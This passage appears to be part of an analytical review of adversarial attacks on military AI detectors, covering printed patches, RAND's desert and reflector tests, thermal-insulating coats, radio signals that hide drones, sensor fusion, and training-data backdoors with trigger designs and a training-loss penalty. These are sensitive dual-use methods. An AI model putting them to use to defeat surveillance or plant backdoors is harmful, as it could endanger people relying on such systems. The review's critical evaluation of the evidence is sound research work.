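On the side street the roof poster lost almost nothing between the screen and the real car. The strips had looked better on the screen and did worse outdoors. The ranges in the last column cover different cars and lighting, and in the car park the same method cut one car's score by about four-fifths and another's by a quarter. (The paper's text puts the largest reduction at 85 percent, but its table supports only 80.)

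At a threshold of 0.5, a pattern would hide a car only if it brought the car's score below 0.5. With strips around it, one car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, which is low enough to hide it. A car that started at 0.9 and lost a quarter of its score would still be detected, at about 0.67.

The outdoor experiment also lacked a random-pattern control, as the team filmed only cars with computed patterns and cars with nothing on them. In the on-screen test, a random pattern cut scores in the car park by 51 percent, twice the reduction from the printed patch on the white car there. Some of the outdoor effect may come from covering part of the roof with bright paper, whatever its pattern.

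Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital half of this work. The strips again reduced the score most, by 86 percent compared with 73 percent for the roof pattern. But the roof pattern reduced mAP slightly more, from 56 percent to 6 percent, compared with 7 percent for the strips. Woo and Lee conclude that the layout that works best in digital tests is not the one that works best outdoors, but the digital ranking itself depends on which measure is used.

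Their paper's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all 11 values are identical to those Du and colleagues reported, so the paper is not a second field test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count it as independent evidence that patches weaken outdoors, which can make the field evidence look broader than it is.

Researchers remain interested in patterns placed beside a target because they leave the target uncovered. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a target's surroundings strongly influence a detector's output. They reported that patterns placed there worked in real scenes and transferred well between aerial detectors. Du's weaker outdoor results for the strips are a reason for caution, since a pattern on the ground is out of position if the vehicle parks slightly off the mark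 or drives away.

### RAND's Jeep in the desert

A RAND experiment produced the most discouraging result for an attacker. Researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a property in the California desert. They shot most of the 22 video sequences from 400 feet, the drone's maximum height in the experiment. The team's two published accounts of the experiment are not fully consistent.

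In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues write that digital patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three models they had trained. Printed patches also interfered with the detectors, but only when the drone was below roughly 100 feet. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper, gives less favorable results for printed patches and reports finding no frame in which one worked as intended.

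The two accounts seem to differ mainly in their definition of success. In the report's example from 100 feet, the patch caused the detector to draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. This error would lower a test score, but an analyst would still see that something was there. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a printed patch hid the Jeep at any height.

"Nearly zero" also needs explaining. The report's figure refers to mAP, and the technical paper gives average recall as well, allowing up to 100 boxes per image. These are the results for the larger of the two digital patches:

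| Images used to train and test the model | mAP, clean | mAP, with patch | Average recall, clean | Average recall, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humvee filmed by a low drone | 71% | 2% | 77% | 73% |
| Cars photographed from aircraft | 45% | 0% | 62% | 1% |
| Mixed objects in satellite images | 5% | 2% | 12% | 3% |

Only the second model missed nearly all the objects it had detected without the patch. The first still found most of the Humvees, so its mAP probably fell sharply because false boxes received higher confidence scores than the correct ones. The third performed so poorly on clean images that a patch could not make it much worse.

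The false boxes result from how the RAND team computed the patches. Its method rewards any increase in the detector's total error, including a confident box around a piece of coloured paper, whereas Du's formula rewards only a low score. Hartnett and colleagues describe the digital patch as a kind of decoy that draws detections away from real objects. Judging such a patch only by whether it hides a Jeep is odd, and they acknowledge that even a working one would have replaced one detection on the vehicle with several.

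Two checks narrowed down the cause of the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets still produced false boxes, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Digital patches pasted into the desert footage also worked, so the background had not caused the failure. The researchers suspect the change in scale did. The smaller patch covered a square 48 metres across in the satellite images, but they printed it on a sheet four feet (1.2 metres) wide, about 40 times smaller. In a separate digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its original size cancelled its effect.

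This probably explains much of the disagreement with Du and colleagues, who computed their patterns for a known place, height and print size. Their patches lowered scores at heights of 131 and 197 feet. RAND's 100 feet is therefore the height at which one set of patches stopped having any visible effect on one set of cameras and models, not a general limit.

### Why the effect shrinks outdoors

A patch affects a detector only through the camera pixels that cover it. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground, as in the launcher example, RAND's four-foot sheet is about five pixels wide. A pattern of 160 by 160 coloured squares then reaches the detector as roughly 25 blocks of averaged colour. Zooming in would restore the detail, but the enemy controls the zoom, and zooming would also change the size at which the pattern appears.

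Shrestha and colleagues measured this decline in a simulated city, where they could set the camera's position exactly. With the camera 19 to 30 metres up, a two-metre roof decal made one segmentation model miss 69 percent of the vehicles it had previously located. Between 50 and 63 metres, the rate was under 4 percent. Viewing angle also mattered, because a flat pattern looks squashed from the side. The decal's success rate fell from 29 percent within ten degrees of straight overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. The same decal had too little effect on detectors to show a trend, so these rates should not be applied to them.

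Light seems to matter less. In the same simulation, success ranged only from 11 to 17 percent between evening and morning. Results for one of Du's cars were almost identical in sun and shade, while another was somewhat better hidden in shade. Conditions were harsher in the desert, where the Jeep reflected glare, drove through its own dust and disappeared behind trees. These conditions distorted the patch and also made the vehicle harder to detect without one.

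An attacker can design a pattern around the limited range of colours that a printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the results 46 percent less colourful on average than the colours they had requested. They then restricted their search for a pattern to colours the printer could produce. The restricted pattern was more effective against three of the six standard segmentation models and less effective against two of the four detectors. The team found that neither duller colours nor a smaller choice of colours explained these differences.

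A camera's electronics adjust colour, contrast and sharpness before the detector processes the frame. Woo and Lee cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that differences in this processing between cameras can strongly affect whether a patch works. An attacker who has tested a pattern on one camera therefore cannot assume that it will work on another.

### Comparing a computed pattern with a plain one

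A patch may work only because it covers part of the object. To isolate the effect of the computed pattern, Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed decal with an ordinary decal of the same size, on 2,534 simulated views of a box truck and two pickups. With the computed decals, the four detectors missed 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they had previously found, compared with 1 to 5 percent with the ordinary decals. Computing the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, when the search for a pattern had access to one of the detectors itself.

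Some segmentation models were far more vulnerable, and on the weakest the computed decal added 60 points. On another, the decal succeeded against 12.7 percent of vehicles, and a plain grey square succeeded against 8.2 percent, almost two-thirds as many.

The team also tested printed copies of the decal on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, from distances that made the models look like full-size vehicles seen from the air. In 21 pairs, the apparent height fell within the range they had simulated, and the decal failed in all of them. It succeeded only once, in a closer shot outside that range.

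With zero successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is above the 12.1 percent the simulation predicted. The authors acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a patch that fails in reality from one that works as often as predicted. The evidence may be weaker still, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and shots from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts once, zero successes in seven attempts rules out only rates above about 35 percent.

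### Covering the whole vehicle

A pattern covering the entire vehicle avoids some of the problems of a roof poster, since part of it faces the camera from any side. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, computed one for a 1:24 scale model car, using a detailed digital reconstruction that let them vary the viewpoint and lighting. They photographed the car from all sides, about 1,200 times for each pattern they compared. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91 percent on the plain car to 28 percent on the patterned one. For the patterned car, it was 18 percent in normal light and 36 percent in low light.

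This is the strongest result on a physical object among these studies, but it provides little evidence about surveillance from the air. The work concerns self-driving cars, and the camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from a model car, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real one. The attackers also had access to the exact detector they were targeting. In simulation, the same method reduced YOLOv3's score from 53 percent to 2 percent, but it affected two larger, newer vision models much less. DINO fell from 90 percent to 74 percent and GLIP from 94 percent to 67 percent. A pattern tuned to an old detector may be only moderately effective against the one an enemy uses.

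### Whether a patch gives itself away

Hiding a truck under a pattern would achieve little if the pattern itself were easy to spot. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Adam Van Etten computed 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, and tested whether the patches themselves could be detected. The patches often fooled the vehicle detector, but they were on average 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles, and Van Etten questioned whether such patches should be called camouflage.

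The finding resembles Newdick's point that a drone could learn to seek out striped trucks. It holds only if the defender expects patches and has examples to train on, and an attacker could switch to a pattern that looks different. Van Etten also added the patches digitally, so they were crisp. Blur at long range would make a real patch harder to spot as well as less effective. Printed patches should be easiest to find at short range, where they work best.

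### RAND's verdict and its limits

RAND's report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker needs a lot of information about the model, cannot control the camera's height or angle, and often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. They estimate that a patch for long-range use might have to be the size of a football field. The patches in the satellite images covered a similar area of ground, and a patch that large would suit a fixed site better than a truck.

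The evidence supports Zhang and colleagues on surveillance from high altitude. No field test described above showed a printed patch lowering a detector's score from more than 60 metres away, and military surveillance aircraft fly far higher. Their case is weaker for small attack drones, which they did not study. These drones fly low and finish close to the target, at distances where printed patterns have had some effect. But the target grows rapidly in the picture as a drone approaches, and a pattern that stops working when its size changes by a tenth would not protect the target for long.

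The report's largest omission is deception. Zhang and colleagues studied only misses and left false alarms for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Yet false boxes were a prominent effect of their own digital patches. An enemy who could produce them with printed sheets would have decoys much cheaper than wooden rocket launchers, and could use them to fill an analyst's queue. In the desert test, the printed patches caused no false boxes on the sheets when filmed from the air, so there is no evidence that this works either. But the researchers had not designed the test around decoys, so their conclusion about hiding is not a reason to rule decoys out.

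The team also had limited resources. It used a single attack method, and each detector took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics processor. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture. They did not compare the patches with nets or ordinary paint, so the claim that simpler methods work better is based on reasoning, although the grey square gives it some support.

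### One glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that even an excellent patch would fail on a moving vehicle. If the patch works in 99 percent of frames, a detector running on video at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle accurately.

The arithmetic is correct if errors in successive frames are independent, an assumption stated in an endnote. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow for an ordinary tracker. A tracker that requires a detection in three frames out of five would confirm this vehicle only about once every hour and a half, because detections so rarely fall close together. A tracker that accepted any detection in a single frame would find the vehicle sooner, but would also accept every false alarm. At 50 kilometres an hour the vehicle travels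 46 metres between detections, and on a busy road the software could easily link the next detection to a different truck.

Independence is also unlikely. Like the timber lorry that resembles a launcher in frame after frame, a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The invented cases below all have the same 99 percent success rate:

| When the detector finds the vehicle | Typical wait for a detection | What the three-in-five tracker does |
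|---|---|---|
| In random single frames | 3.3 seconds | Confirms the vehicle about every 90 minutes |
| For one full second at a time | 100 seconds | Confirms it each time, then loses it |
| Throughout one flight in every 100 | Dozens of flights | Follows it for one whole flight and misses it on the other 99 |

In the second case, the vehicle covers about 1.4 kilometres between detections, but each detection is enough to alert an analyst. In the third, the patch protects the vehicle completely on almost every flight. Clustered errors can therefore help either side, and the 99 percent figure alone is not enough to determine which side benefits.

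The little evidence available suggests that the frames in which a vehicle is hidden cluster together. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed their model vehicles, the decal barely changed the detector's confidence from six of the seven camera positions and reduced it by 0.15 from the other. Field tests would settle the question if they reported how long a vehicle stayed hidden without a break, as well as the share of frames in which it was hidden.

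## Radar, infrared and radio detection, and combining sensors

Printed patches work by changing the colours a camera records, but armed forces also look for targets with radar, heat cameras and radio receivers, none of which records colour. RAND's Zhang and colleagues argue that combining different kinds of sensor further reduces the risk from attacks on detectors. That holds only if an enemy cannot easily fool the sensors at the same time.

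### What each sensor measures

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and a computer combines the echoes from the whole flight path into one sharp image. It works at night and through cloud. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect much of the pulse back to the radar, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright spots. The pattern of spots changes with the direction of the radar. Even analysts need special training to read these images.

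A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off. The radiation from each square metre is

*j* = *ε* · *σ* · *T*⁴

where *T* is the surface's absolute temperature, *σ* is a physical constant and *ε* is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so at the same temperature the ceramic emits six times as much.

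A radio detector picks up the signals that pass between a drone and its operator. Software turns them into a spectrogram, an image that shows time on one axis, frequency on the other and signal strength as brightness. An ordinary image detector then draws boxes around the signal bursts and identifies the type of drone.

A pattern printed to fool a visible-light camera has little effect on radar, infrared or radio detection. The ink is far thinner than the roughly three-centimetre wavelength of a typical imaging radar, and a radio receiver does not form an image of the drone. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, therefore sort attacks by what the sensor measures, such as colour, heat or radar reflection. Infrared patterns have to be simpler than printed ones. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, explain that heat spreads through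 a material and thermal cameras have low resolution, so fine detail disappears and only broad warm and cold areas remain.

### RAND's reflector experiment

The closest radar equivalent of a patch is a corner reflector. It consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, and it sends a radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide is cheap and portable, and its echo can obscure nearby objects. Zhang and colleagues tested such reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector on SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, pasted into larger landscapes, and then added the calculated echo of a reflector to the images.

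| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Because mAP also penalises wrong labels, some of the 25-point drop may come from vehicles that the detector found but mislabelled. The test of the retrained detector kept the reflector in the same central position, so the recovery does not show how well the detector would work if the enemy moved the reflector to one end of the vehicle.

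RAND concluded that AI adds little new weakness to SAR, partly because retraining succeeded and partly because a reflector draws attention to whatever it is meant to hide. Simple software can find bright spots without AI, and a suspicious spot may prompt the other side to send a camera or ask an analyst to look. Reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle's echo completely would be hard to move with the vehicle.

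The team also considered transmitters that record a radar's pulse and send back an altered copy. Such a device can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image, which would deceive analysts as well as software. An enemy who had one would gain nothing by limiting it to signals that fool only AI. However, the device would need to track the radar very accurately.

### Newer evidence on radar

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, give the best reason to doubt RAND's conclusion about reflectors. They attacked a classifier, a model that names a vehicle already centred in a small image. It was 99.6 percent accurate on SAR images of the same ten vehicle types. A program searched for the positions and angles of four simulated reflectors that would cause the most errors across all viewing directions, because an enemy would not know where the radar would fly.

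The classifier mislabeled 69.1 percent of the images it had previously labeled correctly when the reflectors were in the computed arrangement. It mislabeled 7.4 percent when four reflectors were placed at random, still facing four different directions. Both arrangements used four reflectors, so most of the gap probably comes from a weakness in the model that a trained analyst would not have. Some of the random reflectors may have tilted away from the radar and looked dimmer, which would exaggerate the gap.

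Calling a T-72 tank a T-62 counted as a success, so the result does not show that reflectors can hide a vehicle. That mistake would matter little to a commander looking for tanks of any kind. The researchers also had to assume how bright the reflectors would look, because the image collection has no absolute brightness scale. They capped each one at half the brightness of the brightest part of a typical vehicle. A brighter reflector would be easier to notice, as RAND argued.

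The human check that RAND relies on is weaker for radar than for video. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to read, so the user probably depends on software to interpret them. An analyst who cannot easily tell a reflector from part of a tank may accept the classifier's label.

Subtler attacks with transmitters are also possible, at least on a computer. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed patterns that slightly dim parts of a ship's radar image. On 100 test images, their detector's mAP fell from 97.9 to 37.2 percent. It missed 41 percent of the ships instead of 4 percent, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image. An enemy attacking a real radar this way would have to transmit a jamming signal that cancelled part of the ship's echo at exactly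 the right moments. RAND's objection applies here, since anyone able to do that could probably deceive the analyst too, although a faint change might go unnoticed for longer than a crude one.

Lemeire and colleagues wrote that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. RAND's view of transmitters still looks reasonable, but its claim that AI adds no weakness worth exploiting is too strong when applied to reflectors. A fair test would be to fly a radar over the same vehicles with computed reflectors, with random ones and with none.

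### Heat patterns on people and cars

There is much better physical evidence for infrared attacks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat. The squares block body heat and appear black to a thermal camera. A program chose their positions much as it would compute a printed patch. Volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from a camera, and the team ran 6,000 frames through a YOLOv9 detector.

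| Clothing | People missed indoors | People missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Coat with randomly placed squares | 27% | 23% |
| Coat with computed arrangement | 80% | 77% |

Most of the effect comes from how the insulation is arranged, though insulation alone accounts for some of it. The same group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing worked poorly, perhaps because a cold figure still has the outline of a person. The computed coat was less effective above about 30°C, when the aerogel was nearly as warm as the wearer's body. The team also used a fairly high confidence threshold of 0.7, which made misses more likely.

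Hu and colleagues used curved cold packs and needed only the scores the detector returned, not access to its inner workings. Their pattern hid people from YOLOv3 in 92.6 percent of cases overall, falling from 100 percent at six metres to 85 percent at 8.4 metres. In digital tests, success depended heavily on the type of detector, with a rate of 90 percent against Faster R-CNN, an older design, and 20 percent against DETR, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that a computed infrared patch had a success rate 41 percent higher than a plain black one of the same size, which again suggests that the pattern matters as well as the covering.

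Results at these short distances can still be relevant to drones, because detection depends on the number of pixels on a person, and a telephoto lens can show someone 80 metres away as large as a wide lens shows someone at eight. The viewing angle may be a bigger obstacle to applying the results, since a drone often sees a person's head and shoulders from above, while the volunteers in Zhu's test turned around in front of a fixed camera.

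Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, put a printed foam board 1.2 metres wide on a car roof and filmed it from the air. The team includes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so the board warmed unevenly and its printed pattern also appeared in infrared. The researchers had photographed sample boards with visible-light and infrared cameras and trained a small network to predict how warm each colour would look, so they could compute one pattern for both cameras.

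They reported that detectors missed the car in visible and infrared images at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres. If so, a printed patch worked farther away than Du's did, and RAND was wrong to describe such attacks as limited to one type of sensor. But the field evidence consists mainly of example pictures and a list of working distances. The paper also gives success rates of 71.5 and 75.6 percent from what it describes as a real-world comparison with plain coloured boards. Both numbers also appear in its digital results, so they may not come from the field.

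The method's infrared pattern should also fade after dark, when armed forces most need heat cameras. In the team's equation for the board's temperature, colour affects only how much sunlight the board absorbs, so without sunlight every colour settles at air temperature.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by combining materials with different emissivities in one patch. The researchers tested the patch only in simulation and argued that its contrast would survive changes in temperature. Their calculation leaves out reflected heat. A material that emits little reflects more heat from its surroundings, and if the surroundings are as warm as the car, the two effects cancel and the pattern disappears. *MEC-Patch* assumes that the car is warmer, which is reasonable for one that has just been driven but less so for one parked all night.

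### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

RAND was more worried about radio than about radar. It studied software that identifies speakers in intercepted voice messages and found it 82 percent accurate on Chinese recordings. A computed attack reduced accuracy to 70 percent. Lowering the recording's sampling rate, a much simpler method, reduced it to 32 percent. Even lowering the rate by a tenth seriously reduced accuracy, though a listener would not notice the change. The computed attack was not ready for use, because even unaltered messages sent over RAND's radio link were too noisy for the transcription software. Zhang and colleagues still thought that AI could add risk in this field.

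Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues reported in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (December 2025) a successful over-the-air attack on detectors that recognise drones by their radio signals. They recorded signals from four commercial drones, the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600, and trained five detectors to recognise them in spectrograms. They then computed a short radio signal to make the detectors miss one drone but still report the others. A separate transmitter played this signal in a loop, so it did not have to be synchronised with the drone's transmissions. In the digital tests, the attack signal had at most a tenth of the power of the drone's signal. Random noise at that strength had almost no effect.

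For the test over the air, the target was the Mavic 2 Zoom, and the other three drones transmitted at the same time.

| Detector | Target drone's signals missed | Other drones' signals missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 71.5% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv11 | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.3% | 6.9% |

Without the attack, Faster R-CNN missed 3.9 percent of the target's signals. The attackers did not have the detectors' weights, but they had trained their own copies of all five designs on separate recordings. In a digital test, when they computed the attack signal without using the design they were attacking, the target's average precision fell from 90–98 percent to 33–64 percent. An enemy who knows less about the detector should therefore expect a weaker attack.

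The over-the-air results cover only the Mavic 2 Zoom, so the experiment does not show that the method can hide all four drones. Digital results for the others varied widely. Against YOLOv5, the attack cut average precision to 4 percent for the Mavic Air but left it at 90 percent for the Mavic Pro. Every drone was also three metres from the receiving antenna, and the target stayed on one known channel. At a kilometre, buildings and other transmitters would change both signals, and a drone that switched channels could move away from the interference.

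The other drones stayed visible, which is worrying for a force that uses such detectors to protect its own positions. Ordinary jamming often fills the display with noise, which warns the operator, but here the display would look normal while one drone approached. A simpler receiver that raises an alarm at any unusual signal strength could still respond, because the attack adds energy to the band and removes none. However, it would also raise many false alarms in a band crowded with Wi-Fi.

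Some drones can evade radio detectors without an attack of this kind. The Molniya drones in the Zaporizhzhia strike transmitted no radio signals, so a radio detector could not have found them. A force that also wants warning of drones that don't transmit needs radar, cameras or microphones as well as radio detectors.

### How software combines several sensors

Sensor fusion software first converts every detection to the same coordinates and time reference, so that a box in a video frame and a bright spot in a radar image each become a position, a time and a margin of error. It then determines which detections come from the same object. On an empty road, a radar detection ten metres from a truck seen on video is probably that truck, but in a convoy it could be the next vehicle. The software can identify the object only after this matching.

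A majority vote is the simplest way to judge. Suppose that three sensors examine the 10,000 vehicles of the launcher example, and that each misses 10 percent of launchers and wrongly reports 5 percent of other vehicles. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Launchers reported, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| At least one of three | almost 100 | 1,412 | 7% |
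| At least two of three | 97 | 72 | 57% |

The vote reduces both kinds of error, but it works only if at least two sensors examine the object at about the same time. If a drone's camera reports a launcher at 10:00, another drone's infrared camera reports one at 10:10 and a radar satellite reports one at 10:20, the vote never passes because only one of the three sensors reports a launcher at a time.

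A tracker that stores past detections can combine all three, as long as the truck could have driven from each position to the next in ten minutes. Each sensor reports 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles, so each report multiplies the odds that the object is a launcher by 18. The probability that it is a launcher starts at 1 percent and rises to 15 percent after the first report, 77 percent after the second and 98 percent after the third.

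RAND recommends a tracker of this kind, which matches each new detection to known objects regardless of the detection's label. The tracker's memory can also preserve mistakes. If it links reports of two different trucks, it will come to assign high confidence to an object that does not exist.

### When the sensors make the same mistake

These calculations assume that a miss by one sensor makes a miss by another no more likely. If three sensors each miss 10 percent of launchers independently, all three miss the same launcher only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a bridge can hide a launcher from the camera, the infrared camera and the radar at once. If every miss has a shared cause like this, all three sensors miss the same 10 percent of launchers, and the extra sensors detect no additional launchers. The middle row below assumes that a shared cause accounts for half of each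 sensor's misses and that the rest are independent.

| Misses with a shared cause | All three sensors miss | Majority vote misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a moderate amount of shared failure removes most of the benefit of combining sensors. In the middle row, all three sensors fail together 50 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. False alarms can be shared too. If a timber lorry looks like a launcher to all three sensors, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the tracker's estimate should stay at 15 percent instead of rising to 98.

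An enemy can deliberately make different sensors fail on the same target. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, one patch hid vehicles from a YOLOv5 detector in 64.2 percent of visible images and 76.8 percent of infrared ones. If both figures cover the same vehicles, at least 41 percent were hidden in both, because the two percentages add up to 141. A patch like this would probably do little to a radar, so RAND's case for mixing very different sensors still stands. But an enemy can choose a launcher to protect and put both a patch and radar reflectors on it, so that two unrelated methods cause errors on the same target.

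### The Uber crash

RAND used a road accident to show how several sensors can fail together. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car testing Uber's self-driving system hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to RAND's account of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, and the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. A person pushing a bicycle outside a marked crossing was an unusual case for more than one sensor, so a majority vote among the sensors would also have failed.

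The software made the problem worse. It seems to have relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently instead of combining their data. In the last 5.6 seconds, it changed its classification of the woman at least six times, and each change erased the record of her earlier positions. Whenever it classified her as "other", it also treated her as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

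Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. The crash is therefore stronger evidence for keeping past detections than for adding sensors. Military software with the same flaw could lose track of a launcher each time its label switched between "launcher" and "crane", even if some sensor had detected it throughout. Keeping past detections would not have helped if every sensor had failed to detect the woman at all, as all three would fail to detect a launcher under a bridge.

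## Tampered training data, stolen models and captured drones

Patches, reflectors and jamming signals act on a finished detector. An enemy who tampers with the training data can change the detector itself, and one who obtains a copy of the detector can search it for weaknesses without time pressure. Both attacks are harder than camouflaging a vehicle with paint, but a single success could affect every drone that runs the model.

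### Who handles a detector before it reaches the front

Suppose an army wants a detector for the launchers in the earlier example. Its drones film the roads to collect training images, and the enemy influences those images by choosing what to leave at the roadside. A labelling company then draws boxes around the vehicles. Any of its employees, or an intruder who later edits the stored files, could label launchers as lorries or leave them unlabelled.

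An army seldom has enough images of its own, so developers usually start from a public pre-trained model, which has already learned edges, textures and common objects from a very large image collection. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own smaller set. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, states that developing military detectors without public models or datasets is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The model's publisher could have tampered with it, as could anyone who contributed pictures to its training. Checking those pictures by eye is rarely practical. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 328,000 images in the popular COCO collection would need about 114 eight-hour days.

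A contractor then trains the final detector, often on rented computers. The contractor has more power than anyone earlier in the process because it controls the training program as well as the images. Finally, the drones receive the weights as updates, and an intruder on the update server could replace those weights. Rapid updates, such as Maven's overnight retraining in 2022, leave little time to inspect new images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden faults in models, concludes that no single organisation can fully vet the outside data and models it relies on.

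A military can also suspect an AI system's developer of tampering. In September 2026, a US appeals court let the Pentagon keep treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, ruling 2–1 that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dispute concerned a general AI model and the uses its developer would allow, not a hidden fault in a detector. A California judge had found a parallel designation unlawful, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that the appeals ruling stood.

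### How altered images plant a backdoor

The crudest form of data poisoning would be to label thousands of launchers as lorries. Recall would drop, and the first test would probably reveal the problem. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

An attacker might paste an orange square onto some of the launchers in the training images and delete the boxes that label them. The easiest way for the detector to match these altered labels is to learn that an orange square means "no launcher". It still finds other launchers because their labels are correct. A crew could then paint an orange square on a real launcher to hide it from the detector.

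Almost anything can serve as a backdoor trigger, because its effect comes from the training, whereas an adversarial patch must be computed to exploit a weakness that an untouched detector already has. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a mug in *DETOUR*. They also showed why a careless backdoor would fail outdoors. When they trained a detector with the trigger always in the top left corner of the picture, the trigger worked only about 4 percent of the time on average across 144 positions. They therefore inserted the mug into the training images at many positions and sizes and from several angles.

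### Altering the data and controlling the training

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO tested poisoning on military vehicle detectors. They collected 1,456 public images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, pasted a colourful square into the corner of some training images, and relabelled every object in those images as a military truck. They then fine-tuned two YOLO detectors. The table gives the results for the newer one, YOLOv10, with ranges covering nine sizes of square. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

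| Training images altered | Success rate with the square present | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attacker's best result, 52 percent, came from the older detector with 40 percent of the images altered, but that detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94 to 72 percent, a drop any competent tester would notice. The detectors also mistook other vehicles for trucks about as often, and sometimes more often, when the square was absent. The wrong labels had probably made the detectors too likely to classify vehicles as trucks, so the experiment hardly produced a backdoor.

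An attacker who controls the training program can do much better. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = −log[1 − *σ*(*z* − *τ*)]

Here *z* is the detector's raw score for the true class of an object carrying the trigger, *τ* is a limit the attacker chooses, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.02 when *z* is four units below the limit, 0.7 at the limit, and 4 when *z* is four units above it. Training therefore lowers the true class's score when the trigger is present and leaves it alone otherwise.

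The team tested this on everyday objects in COCO and compared it with four methods that alter only the training data.

| Detector | mAP without backdoor | mAP with backdoor | Marked objects that vanish | The same, altering data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39% | 38% | 97% | 29–55% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37% | 36% | 98% | 38–62% |
| DINO | 50% | 44% | 98% | 32–98% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that altering data alone is unreliable, even when the attacker alters much more of it. With an older data-only method, FCOS gave 99 percent of marked objects the attacker's false label, but it also gave 76 percent of them their true label. A marked launcher would then be poorly concealed, because it would appear on the analyst's screen as both a bus and a launcher.

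Other work suggests that tampering with a small share of the data can be enough. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack's success levelled off once about 0.9 percent of the training samples contained it, with no visible loss in ordinary performance. The contrast with TNO's 40 percent is less stark than the percentages imply, because the number of images also depends on the size of the collection. Forty percent of TNO's collection is 582 images, while 0.9 percent of 100,000 images would be 900. The two studies also used different triggers, detectors and relabelling methods.

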